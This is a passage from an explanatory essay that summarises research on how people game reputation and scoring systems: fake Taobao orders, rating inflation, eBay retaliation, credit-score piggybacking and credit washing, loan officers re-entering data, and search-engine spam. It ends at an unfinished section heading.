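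Average commissions on the five sites were between $0.28 and $0.38, and a tracking number cost $0.40 to $0.70. Workers also needed established Taobao accounts, which the sites sold for $0.20 to $0.50. A fake order is far cheaper than a fake Amazon review because the seller doesn't give away a product.

Xu and colleagues compared 4,109 of these shops with 4,000 randomly chosen ones of similar age and business. Among clothing shops, the median shop that bought orders gained 22 to 30 reputation points in four weeks, while the median ordinary shop gained none. The top quarter of shops that bought orders gained at least 50 to 82 points, depending on the shop's age, compared with at least 5 to 8 for the top quarter of ordinary shops. They base their claim that buying orders builds a reputation about ten times as fast on these figures.

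But those points include the fake orders, so the comparison doesn't show that real customers followed. One of the five websites also sold a service that would take over a shop and add 251 points for $96, or 10,001 points for $2,080. The researchers tracked 12 shops that used it. Their scores jumped within a day and then stayed flat for the next 10 to 15 days, which doesn't look like a surge of new customers. Twelve shops over two weeks is too little evidence to be sure, but a shop may need more than a high score to set off the loop.

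Taobao penalised only 89 of the 4,109 shops, or 2.2%, by resetting their reputation to zero or closing them. The researchers watched for only about two months, so some of the others may have been caught later. Even so, a seller paying 70 cents an order could reasonably have seen this as a small risk. Sudden jumps seem to have been riskier, since two of the 12 shops that had them lost their reputations within ten days.

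### Rating inflation

Ratings can lose their meaning even without brokers or fake purchases. If customers give five stars to work they thought was poor, the seller's score rises while the quality stays the same. This is gaming by the definition used here, at least when sellers press for the high score. It is rarely fraud, because the customer is real, the job took place, and no rule defines what five stars means.

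In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a large website where employers hire freelancers for remote work such as programming and data entry. The average rating employers gave rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. The share of jobs with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%. Average ratings also rose in four other marketplaces, including one for home rentals.

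Freelancers might simply have got better. To check, the researchers trained a model on early reviews to predict the number of stars from the written comment, then applied it to later comments. Star ratings rose from 3.96 to 4.86 over about ten years, but the comments alone would have justified a rise to only 4.25. By this estimate about two-thirds of the increase was inflation:

(4.86 − 4.25) / (4.86 − 3.96) ≈ 0.68.

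The true share could be higher, because written praise can become inflated too. Employers who called work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015.

The website had also started asking employers for a private rating, which it promised not to show to freelancers or other employers. Employers were much harsher in private. About 15% said they would probably or definitely not hire the freelancer again, while fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28.4% publicly gave more than four stars. Over nine months, private scores fell while public scores for the same jobs rose slightly.

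In March 2015 the website began publishing averages of the private scores. It updated a freelancer's average only after five new ratings, so that freelancers couldn't tell who had marked them down. Private scores started rising almost at once, while the tone of written comments changed little. Scores rose by about 0.13 points on a ten-point scale relative to what the comments predicted, a small gap that was still growing months later.

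Anonymity should have removed the fear of revenge, so Filippas and colleagues conclude that many employers inflate ratings to avoid harming a freelancer's prospects. They acknowledge it is also possible that freelancers started telling employers how much the private score now mattered.

Their theory is that an employer gives an honest bad rating only if

b > c × Δw,

where b is the satisfaction of telling the truth, Δw is the pay the freelancer loses because of the bad rating, and c is the share of that loss the employer feels, through guilt or trouble. They argue that inflation feeds on itself, because a low rating becomes more damaging as it becomes rarer. Oddly, their formal model has nearly the opposite feature. It allows only good and bad ratings, and when more employers lie, a good rating is worth less, so the penalty for a bad one shrinks. With good freelancers succeeding 80% of the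 time, bad ones 20%, and equal numbers of each, the penalty falls from 36 cents per dollar of successful output when everybody is honest towards 18 cents when nobody is. The spiral probably needs a scale with several steps, on which four stars can turn from a compliment into a complaint.

### Retaliation on eBay

eBay buyers had good reason to fear retaliation for negative ratings. Until spring 2007, buyers and sellers rated each other as positive, neutral or negative, and each rating appeared immediately, so a seller who received a negative rating could give the buyer one in return.

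Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, examined about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007. About 70% of traders left feedback. If they had decided independently, both sides would have left feedback in 49% of transactions, but both did in 64%. Sellers left feedback 87% of the time if the buyer already had, and 51% otherwise.

The two sides' ratings were much more closely correlated when the seller rated second (0.88, where 1 means perfect agreement) than when the buyer did (0.35). When both sides left neutral or negative feedback, the seller had rated second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers who retaliated against a negative rating typically did so within a day.

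Some of this retaliation may have been anger, but it also helped the seller. Other buyers could see it in the seller's history and might hesitate to complain. And since eBay would remove ratings if both sides agreed, a seller who had retaliated could offer to withdraw the negative rating if the buyer did the same.

Bolton and colleagues advised eBay on two possible fixes and tested both in the laboratory. One hid both ratings until both sides had submitted them. The other, which eBay adopted in 2007 after the tests, let buyers add separate ratings of the seller that the seller couldn't answer. The researchers were wary of eliminating reciprocity altogether, because it also encouraged people to report transactions that had gone well. eBay later stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. According to a 2016 study by Klein, Lambertz and Stahl, cited by Filippas and colleagues, this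 made ratings more informative and buyers more satisfied.

Hiding ratings until both sides have submitted theirs has had a limited effect on inflation. Filippas and colleagues cite research on Airbnb, the home-rental company, in which this change reduced five-star ratings by only 1.2%. The freelancing website they studied had always hidden ratings this way, and its scores still inflated. Hiding ratings protects customers from retaliation, but this doesn't help much if they give high ratings mostly out of kindness.

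### Badges, deletions, lawsuits and laws

Amazon's "Verified Purchase" label means that the reviewer bought the product through Amazon. Someone writing a fake review has to buy the product to get the label, but the reviewers in the Facebook groups did so. Among the products that He and colleagues followed, 98% of the reviews Amazon later deleted had the label, compared with 96% of those it left up.

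Deletion was better targeted. Amazon eventually removed about 43% of the reviews on these products, mostly five-star ones, and caught many that were long and had photos. But deletion took more than 100 days on average, with a median of 53, while the median campaign lasted six days, so the seller had already made the extra sales by the time the reviews were removed. According to He and colleagues, there was little sign that Amazon banned the sellers or lowered their products in the search results. They suggest lowering the products' search position when the reviews are deleted, which could make buying reviews unprofitable. This seems right to me, since search position was the benefit that lasted longest.

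Action against the brokers has had mixed results. *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* counted more than 100 Facebook groups, the largest with nearly 200,000 members, and notes that Facebook took most of them down after a lawsuit by Amazon. In 2020, however, He and colleagues saw deleted groups quickly reappear. Xu and colleagues proposed targeting the parts of the business that are harder to replace. The fake-order websites took payment through Alipay, the payment service of Taobao's parent company, Alibaba. Alibaba could have frozen their accounts and worked with delivery firms to check whether parcels existed.

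US law on fake reviews has become stricter. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against a weight-loss supplement company that had bought fake reviews on Amazon. Since October 2024 an FTC rule has specifically banned fake reviews, including those written by AI, and paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. Companies that knowingly break the rule risk civil penalties. It applies to those who write, buy or sell the reviews, and a marketplace isn't liable merely for hosting them.

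British law puts more of the burden on marketplaces. The Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation into misleading reviews in May 2020, and in June 2025 Amazon gave it formal commitments to improve detection and to punish sellers who boost their ratings with fake reviews. Consumer law now explicitly bans fake reviews, and since April 2025 the regulator has been able to fine companies that break consumer law up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without first going to court. Penalties for sellers, which He and colleagues found missing in 2020, may be hard to enforce, since 84% of the sellers whose products the researchers could match to a US trademark record were in China.

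AI can now write a convincing review for almost nothing, but this saves an Amazon seller little. The cost formula doesn't include writing, because the reviewer does it in exchange for the product. The seller still needs a purchase and an American account with a history of reviews. On websites that accept reviews from people who never bought anything, writing was a much larger part of the work, so I expect AI to make more difference there.

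## Raising a credit score without lowering the risk

Unlike fake reviews and fake orders, which depend on false statements, raising a credit score often takes only true information, because borrowers control part of the record the score is based on.

### What a score predicts and what moves it

A credit score ranks people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on a debt. Commercial formulas are secret, but *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) describes one that gives similar results, built by economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. This formula counts people as "bad" if any of their accounts goes 90 days past due within 18 months, and as "good" if they keep paying and never fall 30 days behind. Its inputs come from 312 measures supplied by TransUnion, one of the three big American credit bureaus, which collect lenders' reports on borrowers.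 The measures include the age of a person's oldest account and the number of serious delinquencies. Scores run from 0 to 100, and one point equals roughly five points on FICO, the best-known American score.

These inputs differ greatly in manipulation cost, the money, time or risk it takes to change them. Utilisation, the share of a card's limit that the borrower is using, is probably the easiest to change. It is also informative about risk. In one large group in the Fed's data, people using less than 25% of their limits had a delinquency rate of 0.2% on their own cards, compared with 7.1% for people using 75% or more. Yet a borrower can lower it in a day by paying the card early. Account age is much harder to change, because a two-year-old account takes eight more years to become a ten-year-old one. A missed payment normally stays on an American record for seven years. Anyone who finds a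 quick way to change either of these could sell it to borrowers.

The table sorts some common advice by whether it changes the risk or only the record.

| Advice | What changes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Set up automatic payments | The borrower misses fewer payments | Improvement |
| Pay off card debt for good | The borrower owes less | Improvement |
| Get a genuine error corrected | The record becomes accurate | Neither |
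| Ask for a higher card limit | Utilisation falls, but the debt stays the same | Doubtful |
| Join a parent's card account | An old account appears on the record | Doubtful |
| Pay to join a stranger's card account | An old account appears on the record | Gaming |
| Report a real debt as identity theft | The debt disappears from the record | Gaming and fraud |

Someone who owes $2,000 and has their limit raised from $4,000 to $8,000 halves their utilisation without repaying anything. The extra credit could lower their risk by helping them through a bad month, or raise it by tempting them to borrow more. Joining a parent's card is a doubtful example of raising a score without lowering the risk, because a parent who shares a card may also help with the bills.

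Phone-app lenders, in Kenya and elsewhere, use data that borrowers can change even more easily. Many of their customers have no credit record, so these lenders look at calls, texts and mobile-money transfers instead. Sending extra texts costs almost nothing, and relatives can pass the same money back and forth to make an account look busy. In a Kenyan field experiment, people changed how they used their phones when a formula rewarded it. It is less clear how much such changes have made lenders' forecasts less accurate in ordinary use.

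### Renting a stranger's card history

An authorised user may spend on somebody else's credit card without being liable for the debt. American lenders usually report the account's full history under both names, so one person's years of on-time payments can appear on another person's record almost at once.

A rule against discrimination helped make this possible. In the 1970s, married women complained that they couldn't get credit because lenders had reported joint accounts in their husbands' names alone. The Federal Reserve's Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, requires lenders to report an account for a spouse who is an authorised user, and to consider that history when the spouse applies for credit. The rule doesn't appear to require reporting for other authorised users, according to America's Credit Unions' *Authorized Users on Credit Cards and Credit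 Reporting*. But lenders generally report all authorised users without marking which are spouses. Scoring companies couldn't tell which users were spouses, so FICO traditionally gave every authorised-user account the same weight as the person's own accounts.

In 2007 companies began selling people places as authorised users on strangers' credit cards, a practice called piggybacking. Buyers paid $1,000 to $2,000, and a cardholder could earn about $200 a month. The buyer received neither the card nor its number. Brokers looked for accounts between two years and several decades old, often with limits above $50,000. The credit bureau received true information, since the buyer really was an authorised user.

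Sequence Inc.'s *Credit Industry Fighting Against Piggybacking* (2007) shows that a crackdown on piggybacking was in the news by June 2007. Fair Isaac, the company behind FICO, announced that its next score would ignore authorised-user accounts. It later decided to give them less weight instead, partly because of the equal-credit rules. VantageScore, a competing score, left them out.

To see how much a buyer could gain, Avery and colleagues added one imaginary card to each of 232,467 credit records from June 2003 and recalculated the scores. The card dated from March 1987 and had a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no missed payments.

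| Group | Average score before | Average gain | Subprime borrowers who moved into a better category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50.0 | 6.9 | 28% |
| Oldest account under two years old | 37.9 | 22.4 | 43% |
| Two or fewer accounts of their own | 44.6 | 19.4 | 50% |
| Two or more delinquencies in the past two years | 11.3 | 5.8 | 8% |

A gain of 22.4 points is equivalent to more than 100 points on the FICO scale. Leaving subprime, the riskiest category, can determine whether someone gets a loan and at what price. The imaginary card helped newcomers much more than people with several recent delinquencies, who had many other negative marks on their records. These figures are close to an upper limit because the economists chose an unusually good card. They did not try to count how many people had actually bought one, which is hard to determine from bureau data.

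Avery and colleagues also rebuilt the scoring model without authorised-user accounts to see who would lose. Among people who had such accounts, scores fell by only 0.3 points on average. Married women lost slightly more than married men, but still less than a third of a point, and their average score remained higher. Black borrowers' scores barely changed. People with two or fewer accounts of their own lost the most, 5.2 points, followed by people whose oldest account was less than two years old, who lost 4.4. The sample excludes anyone who had only authorised-user accounts, so the study may miss some of the people who would have been hurt most.

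The rebuilt model was also slightly worse at predicting who would repay. The economists compared the share of bad borrowers below each score with the share of good borrowers below it, and used the largest gap as their measure. The gap barely shrank across the whole sample, from 57.1 to 57.0 percentage points, but it fell from 42.7 to 40.2 for people with two or fewer accounts. So authorised-user accounts were most informative about the people who had the most to gain from renting one. The records date from before the rental companies appeared, and the accounts may have become less informative since.

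### Loan officers who re-enter the data

Bank staff can have as much reason as borrowers to get an application approved. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013) studied 242,011 consumer loan applications made at a large European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. Loan officers entered the applicant's details, and software returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). A rating worse than the cut-off meant automatic rejection, which the officer couldn't override. But the officer could change the details and ask for a new rating.

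The bank paid loan officers bonuses of up to 25% of salary, based on the volume and terms of their loans but not on whether borrowers repaid. It checked a random sample of the paperwork afterwards. Its main systems kept only the last scoring attempt for each application, but one risk-management system stored them all, which the officers generally didn't know. It recorded 442,255 attempts, an average of 1.83 per application.

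One officer entered a request for €4,000 from a customer with €23,000 of debts and a monthly income of €1,900. The rating was 12, one notch short of approval. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, which brought the rating to 11. The officer then raised the debts to €19,000, saw the application fail again, changed them back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

Officers might make several attempts just to fix mistakes. A change in the bank's rules helps distinguish this from manipulation. On 1 January 2009 the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 but did not change the officers' sales targets. Applications that first scored 12 would have passed under the old cut-off but now failed, and the average number of attempts on them rose by 0.83. Applications that first scored 11 or better showed almost no change.

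Repeated attempts were also associated with more defaults at the cut-off. Among loans approved at a rating of exactly 11 after the change, 10.1% of those with more than two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.8% of those with one or two. Under the old cut-off, the figures at a rating of 14 were 12.2% and 7.1%. There was no significant difference at ratings safely above the cut-off, where an officer had little to gain from changing the data. Reductions in recorded debts and costs were particularly associated with default. Leaving a debt off the form is easy, whereas adding income requires a supporting document. In a later version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) estimate that these incentives cut the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

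An experiment at another lender suggests that pay is a large part of the problem. When the lender switched loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume, the officers issued 31% more loans and the default rate rose by 28% (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014, *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*). Those officers also had some influence over approvals, so laxer judgement could explain part of the rise.

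### What lenders stopped asking

A model that predicts loan defaults can also fail when everybody enters the data correctly. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) reports an example from American subprime mortgages between 1997 and 2006. Lenders were increasingly securitising these loans, or selling them to investors, so they had less reason to collect information that the models didn't use.

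A lender that keeps a loan wants to know whether the borrower's job is insecure or an appraiser has overvalued the house. Rajan and colleagues call this soft information, because an outsider can't verify it. Investors who bought loans could see the borrower's FICO score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, but not whether the lender had asked further questions. If investors pay the same price either way, a lender that plans to sell the loan saves money by not asking.

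Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 applicants have identical scores. Eighty of them have a 5% chance of defaulting, and the other twenty have a 40% chance, which an interview would reveal. A lender that interviews everyone rejects the twenty, and 5% of its loans default. A lender that skips the interviews approves all 100, and its default rate is

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%.

A model fitted to the careful lender's loans would predict 5% for both lenders, because all its inputs are the same.

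The mortgage data fit this account. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios together explained 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006, so lenders were apparently relying less on other information. Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders securitised relatively few. The model predicted too few defaults on loans made from 2001 onwards, and its errors grew as securitisation did. The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and small deposits. They were also larger for loans with little documentation, where further questions would have been most useful.

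Falling house prices do not fully explain the error. The model was already predicting too few defaults on loans from 2001 to 2004, while prices were rising. About half of the error remained even when the researchers kept refitting the model on newer loans and added later changes in house prices. The missing questions are also unlikely to be the only cause, because default models have failed at times when private securitisation hardly existed.

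As Rajan and colleagues point out, this is an example of the Lucas critique. The lenders changed which people with a given score received loans, without falsifying any scores.

### Mass disputes and copied letters

A successful dispute can remove a bad debt from a record years early. American law lets people challenge errors, and a provision called section 605B requires a credit bureau to block a debt within four business days of receiving an identity theft report. This helps real victims, but it can also work for someone who did run up the debt. Disputing accurate debts as theft or error until the bureau deletes them is called credit washing.

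Many people send these disputes through the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator that passes complaints on to companies. The CFPB received more than 150,000 complaints about credit reporting in 2019 and more than five million in 2025. They made up 88% of all its complaints in 2025, according to *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. The CFPB blames the increase on several overlapping causes, including credit repair firms, social media influencers and AI tools.

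*How the CFPB Complaint Database Was Overrun* (McKenna, 2026), which a fraud blogger prepared with the AI model Claude Fable 5, compares the texts of 3.8 million published complaints. In 2025, 59% of complaints matched another word for word, up from 3% in 2015. In total, 204 letters and their close variants account for 23% of all complaints. TikTok videos teach people to use the most popular letter, and online shops sell it in packs for $5 to $15. Shared wording doesn't prove a claim is false. Two of the templates are the Federal Trade Commission's own sample letter, with "dispute" changed to "delete".

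Some of the letters clearly came from AI. McKenna found 103 complaints that still included a chatbot's opening line. Another letter, filed 5,097 times, begins with "the quiet humdrum of everyday life" and lapses into broken English where software inserted the list of accounts. These are minimum counts, since a filer who deletes the chatbot's greeting leaves no obvious trace. Software also produces variants, presumably to get past filters for duplicates. Of 9,617 complaints based on one identity theft letter, 9,345 had unique wording.

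McKenna argues that copying a template works, because 46% of the template complaints ended in a correction, deletion or similar relief, compared with 21% of the others. But 90% of the template complaints were about the three big credit bureaus, compared with 40% of the others, so the gap may partly reflect differences in how bureaus and banks handle complaints. The CFPB also found that companies had defined relief differently. A fairer test would compare copied and original complaints about the same bureau and the same kind of problem.

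The CFPB announced changes to its complaint system in June 2026. People who create an account must now verify an email address and a mobile number, third parties must disclose their involvement, and consumers see a notice telling them to dispute errors with the credit bureaus before complaining to the CFPB. The CFPB also plans to check addresses and has given companies standard definitions for reporting how they closed a complaint. National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes* reports that the bureaus' trade association had asked for a prominent notice.

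ProPublica found that TransUnion and Experian had already sharply reduced the share of complaints they resolved in consumers' favour, with TransUnion granting relief about half as often by October 2025. ProPublica links this to the weakening of the CFPB under the Trump administration. The bureaus may also have been rejecting more copied letters, but a lower relief rate can't show whether they rejected the right ones. Complaints to the three bureaus increased so much that the number ending in non-monetary relief still rose, from 1.3 million in 2024 to 2.1 million in 2025.

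Consumer advocates object that the new notice will deter people with real errors on their records. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center (2026) called it an apparent "effort to stifle complaints" and said the law that created the CFPB doesn't require anyone to go to the credit bureaus first. An honest person now has to complete an extra step that a credit repair firm can build into its software.

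### The burden on honest applicants

Milli and colleagues measure this kind of harm with what they call the social burden of a rule. For a decision rule f,

B(f) = E[lowest cost of getting accepted | the person deserves acceptance].

In lending, the burden is the average amount that people who would repay must spend to reach the required score. The average includes those who already qualify and so need to spend nothing.

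A lender that expects applicants to inflate their scores can protect itself by raising its cutoff. On the Fed's 0–100 scale, borrowers typically need about 58 for a prime loan. Suppose each extra point costs $10 in time and fees. A reliable borrower with a score of 50 must spend $80 to reach 58, or $140 if the lender raises the cutoff to 64. For an equally reliable borrower with the same score but less money or worse information, each point might cost $20, for a total of $160 at the old cutoff and $280 at the new one. The higher cutoff costs both borrowers more and widens the gap between their costs from $80 to $140.

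Raising the score needed for a loan can widen the gap in burden between groups even if everyone faces the same costs. In a set of 301,536 credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. A higher threshold therefore left the Black borrowers with more points to gain, and the gap in burden grew with the threshold at every cost per point the researchers tried. Those costs were assumed, and nobody had measured what raising a score actually costs borrowers of either race.

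The model also assumes that raising a score never makes anyone a better borrower. If some people reach the higher bar by paying off debt for good, part of the burden produces real improvement. The model further assumes that it is always harder to look more creditworthy, and that any two records implying the same chance of repayment are equally hard to reach. Piggybacking breaks this assumption, because $1,500 can buy a history that would otherwise take years to build.

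Lenders can sometimes do better by giving less weight to whatever is easy to fake than by raising the required score for everyone. When FICO did this with authorised-user accounts, rented credit histories became less valuable, and people with long records of their own had little to lose. But the change probably lowered the scores of some young borrowers who really shared a card with a parent.

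## Web pages written to rank in search engines

A website owner can edit a page, wait for Google to read it again and see whether it ranks higher, whereas a borrower can't easily tell which change moved a credit score. People have done this since the 1990s. It is called search engine optimisation (SEO) and ranges from writing a clear title to buying thousands of links. Google keeps changing its ranking in response. It was still releasing updates against spam in August and September 2026, according to *User First Intelligence* (2026).

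### A three-page web and a link farm

Early search engines ranked pages mostly by the words on them, which page owners control. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, added a signal that other people control. Their PageRank formula, published in 1998, treats a link to a page as a recommendation and gives more weight to links from pages that score highly themselves.

Imagine a reader wandering the web. 85% of the time the reader follows a random link on the current page, and 15% of the time jumps to a random page anywhere. A page's score is the share of time the reader spends there:

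score = 0.15/N + 0.85 × (s₁/l₁ + s₂/l₂ + …),

where N is the number of pages on the web, and each page that links to this one contributes its own score s divided by its number of links l.

Suppose the whole web is three pages about running shoes, written by Amy, Ben and Cara. Amy's page links to the other two, and they each link only to hers. Her page's score is 0.05 + 0.85 × (0.257 + 0.257), or about 49%. Cara then builds a link farm of ten empty pages that exist only to link to another page.

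| Page | Before the farm | Farm added, Cara still links to Amy | Farm added, Cara links only to the farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | 48.6% | 41.3% | 3.3% |
| Ben | 25.7% | 18.7% | 2.6% |
| Cara | 25.7% | 28.5% | 44.6% |
| Each farm page | – | 1.2% | 4.9% |

Every page gets a small score just for existing, and the farm pages pass most of theirs to Cara, which puts her ahead of Ben. Amy stays ahead of Cara as long as Cara links to her, because that link passes Cara's gains on to Amy. When Cara links only to the farm, a reader who reaches her page goes back and forth between it and the empty pages until the next random jump. Cara's page then scores 13 times as much as Amy's, even though nobody new has recommended it, and the empty pages also outscore Amy's.

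On the real web, a farm of ten pages would barely raise its target's score, because N, the number of pages, is in the billions and the score each page gets just for existing is tiny. A farm needs either a huge number of pages or links from pages that already have good links themselves. Owners of those well-linked pages could charge for links.

### From keyword stuffing to borrowed reputations

Keyword stuffing exploits the match between the words in a query and the words on a page. Examples in Google's current spam policies include phrases repeated until they sound unnatural and blocks of city names. A page's owner can hide the extra words from human readers with white text on a white background. Search engines began ranking pages by links partly to counter keyword stuffing, but Google's Penguin update of April 2012 still targeted it, so it had presumably worked, at least sometimes, for 15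 years or more. A milder form survives, and *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) notes that using a query term moderately more often usually raises a page's score.

Buying links exploits the signal in the three-page example. Google manually penalized some buyers, including J.C. Penney, and Penguin automatically lowered the rankings of sites with suspicious links. Buying links was evidently still worthwhile in 2012, 14 years after Page and Brin published their formula. In 2016 Google built Penguin into its main ranking system and began to ignore bad links more often than it demoted the sites they pointed to. This also made it less useful to buy bad links to a competitor's site to lower its ranking.

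Google's policies still list eleven kinds of link spam, including forum comments signed with phrases such as "best pizza san diego". They allow paid links if the page's code marks them as sponsored, so that Google doesn't count them as recommendations. They ban link exchanges only if they are "excessive", so the consultants in Ziewitz's fieldwork would still have to guess how many exchanges Google allows.

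Mass-produced articles exploit rare queries, for which there is little competition. In the late 2000s, companies known as content farms paid writers a few dollars an article to cover whatever people were searching for, and each thin article benefited from belonging to a big site. The big farms had done well for perhaps five years when Google's Panda update of February 2011 began scoring the quality of whole sites, so that thin pages could lower the rankings of a site's other pages. The update noticeably affected about 12% of American searches.

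Software later made articles even cheaper to produce. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) introduced a rule against "scaled content abuse", which means generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings. It replaced a rule about automatically generated text, because Google couldn't always tell whether software alone had written a poor page. The new rule applies however the pages were written, but it depends on the publisher's purpose, which is also hard to observe. Another new rule covers people who buy an expired domain for its reputation, for example to put casino pages on a former elementary school's site.

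Such updates probably don't improve results across the board. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) describes an audit during which Google completed three core updates and two spam updates, with little effect on the average quality of the websites it returned. The average could hide improvements for some searches, but the audit also followed 375 searches for which Google had once warned of poor results. The warnings later disappeared, although many of the results stayed poor.

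The fourth trick exploits the reputation of a whole website. Google generally ranks a new page as if it were about as good as the rest of its domain, so a payday loan advertisement ranks higher on a university's site than on its own. *Explaining site reputation abuse* (Rijo, 2026) cites a practitioner's estimate that a placement cost from $600 to more than $2,000, depending on the host. Some spammers avoid paying through "reflected search poisoning", in which they write links that make a popular website display their text, and then get Google to index the result. *Reflected Search Poisoning for Illicit Promotion* (2024) reports that in a September 2023 Google search for the Chinese phrase for "USA diploma", all of the top 20 results were advertisements for fake certificates planted this way.

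Google announced its policy on "site reputation abuse" in March 2024 and began enforcing it that May. Within a day or so, the coupon sections of CNN, USA Today, Fortune and the Los Angeles Times had stopped ranking. Human reviewers imposed these penalties, each of which covered only the offending section. Publishers could try moving the section elsewhere on their site, but Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) warned that this might count as evasion and bring broader penalties.

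The practice was years old by then. Google's penalties reached European publishers about eight months later, in a wave that Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To Europe* (2025) reported in January.

### A year of searching for the best products

Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, investigated the common complaint that spam is taking over search results. They ran 7,392 searches, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", on Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that shows Google's results. They saved the top 20 results on 24 August 2022 and then about every two weeks from 26 October 2022 to 19 September 2023. They also ran the searches on ChatNoir, a simple research engine that website owners have no reason to optimise for, and examined 79 million pages from a large web collection.

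The main measure was affiliate links, which earn a website a commission when readers click through to a shop or buy something. These links give reviewers a reason to care more about traffic than about testing products, though they aren't spam in themselves.

| Where the pages came from | Pages with affiliate links | Pages that looked like reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Google, through Startpage | 29% | 54% |
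| Bing | 42% | 59% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 59% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 39% |
| Web collection | 2.35% | 7% |

These shares are all below half, although the paper's abstract says that a majority of search results use affiliate marketing. The contrast between 29% and 2.35% also looks worse than it is, because the searches asked for reviews, and reviews are where people put affiliate links. Dividing the first column by the second corrects for this, but only roughly, since some pages with affiliate links aren't reviews. The result is 0.54 for Google and 0.46 for ChatNoir, which is not a big difference. Bing's ratio is 0.71, so its problem seems more serious.

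It is harder to say how many pages had been optimised. Bevendorff and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 80% of web pages use SEO in some form, which is too broad to separate good pages from bad. In their own data, pages nearer the top of the results had, on average, more affiliate links, longer text and more repetitive wording. Some of these correlations were almost perfect, but they are based on averages at each of the 20 positions, so they can't be used to predict where a particular page will rank.

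The researchers also sorted the most frequent sites by hand. Of 45 sites from Google's results, four were spam and seven were "review farms", which mass-produce low-effort product lists. On DuckDuckGo, 19 of 62 were spam. The two people sorting them sometimes disagreed over whether a site was a magazine or a review farm.

Bevendorff and colleagues conclude that search engines' updates work against spam, but mostly for a short time. Spam sites often vanished from Google's results within two weeks of an update, and some later came back. On the pages with the most affiliate links, the number of those links dropped sharply after September 2022 and fell again after updates in February and April 2023, but rose slowly between updates. On Bing, the same measure fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023 but was still high at the end. Over the year, affiliate spam in Google's results decreased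 somewhat, while the text on the pages became steadily more repetitive.

Google's updates may have caused the drops, but the timing is weak evidence because eleven substantial updates fell within the study, so almost any drop would have followed one of them. The largest drop came in the two-month gap between the first and second rounds of searches, when Google released at least two updates, and the data can't separate their effects. Bing's improvement is even harder to explain. Microsoft may have cracked down on spam, or spammers may have abandoned sites that no longer got visitors from Google.

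### Why the results grow alike

Raifer, Raiber, Tennenholtz and Kurland studied the page writers' side of this contest in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (2017). They held ranking competitions in which students wrote short documents for given queries. After each round, the students saw the ranking and could revise their documents for the next one, but they did not know the ranking formula. Over time, the students began to imitate the documents that had won earlier rounds.

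Copying the winner is a sensible strategy. Suppose the score depends only on how often a page mentions the query term, and falls off equally on either side of some ideal number. Three pages mention the term 5, 8 and 12 times, and the page with 8 wins. The ideal number must then be between 6.5 and 10. An author who copies the winner is at most 2 mentions away from it, while one who stays at 12 could be off by 5.5. *Competitive Retrieval* summarises a general result from Raifer and colleagues that if a ranking formula has a single peak and authors don't know where it is, there is an equilibrium in which they all imitate earlier winners. In this equilibrium, each author minimises the most regret they could feel on learning where the peak was.

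When pages copy the top-ranked result, a reader who got nothing from the original is unlikely to get much from the copies, and the copies may repeat its mistakes. The results still look good when graded one at a time, because a copy of a relevant page is usually relevant too. The product-review study found repetitive text, which fits this pattern, but it measured repetition within pages, not similarity between them. A search engine could reward pages for being different from each other, and *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) studies competition under that kind of ranking.

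To imitate successful pages, optimisers also need to see which pages rank well. *User First Intelligence* cites trade press reports that, since September 2026, Google has sent altered results to suspected rank trackers, services that tell website owners where their pages rank. Ahrefs, which sells SEO tools, estimated that this affected 5% to 20% of result pages, depending on the tracker. If the reports are right, optimisers now have worse information about what works.

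### Whether optimisation helps searchers

The case for SEO is that a good page is useless if nobody finds it. *Reflected Search Poisoning for Illicit Promotion*, which covers the promotion of fake diplomas, describes legitimate SEO as guiding search engines to the most relevant pages. A clinic that publishes its advice only as text inside images may rank badly for reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice. Retyping the same advice as ordinary text changes the information Google uses to rank the page and makes the ranking more accurate.

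The case against SEO is that owners of worse pages can use most of the same techniques. Bevendorff and colleagues cite a user study of medical websites in which people saw less expertise in the more heavily optimised pages. This may be because sites with less expertise have more need of SEO, rather than because SEO made their pages worse. Good sites also have to optimise just to keep their place once their rivals do, and creditworthy borrowers face the same kind of burden when a lender raises its cutoff.

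Whether a change to a page games the search engine depends largely on whether it provides new, accurate information. An accurate title usually does, but another 500 words of padding on a list of headphones does not. Product reviews seem to get more padding than pages like a council's guide to bin collections, because more traffic brings reviewers more commission whether or not their advice is good.

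### The European challenge to Google's policy

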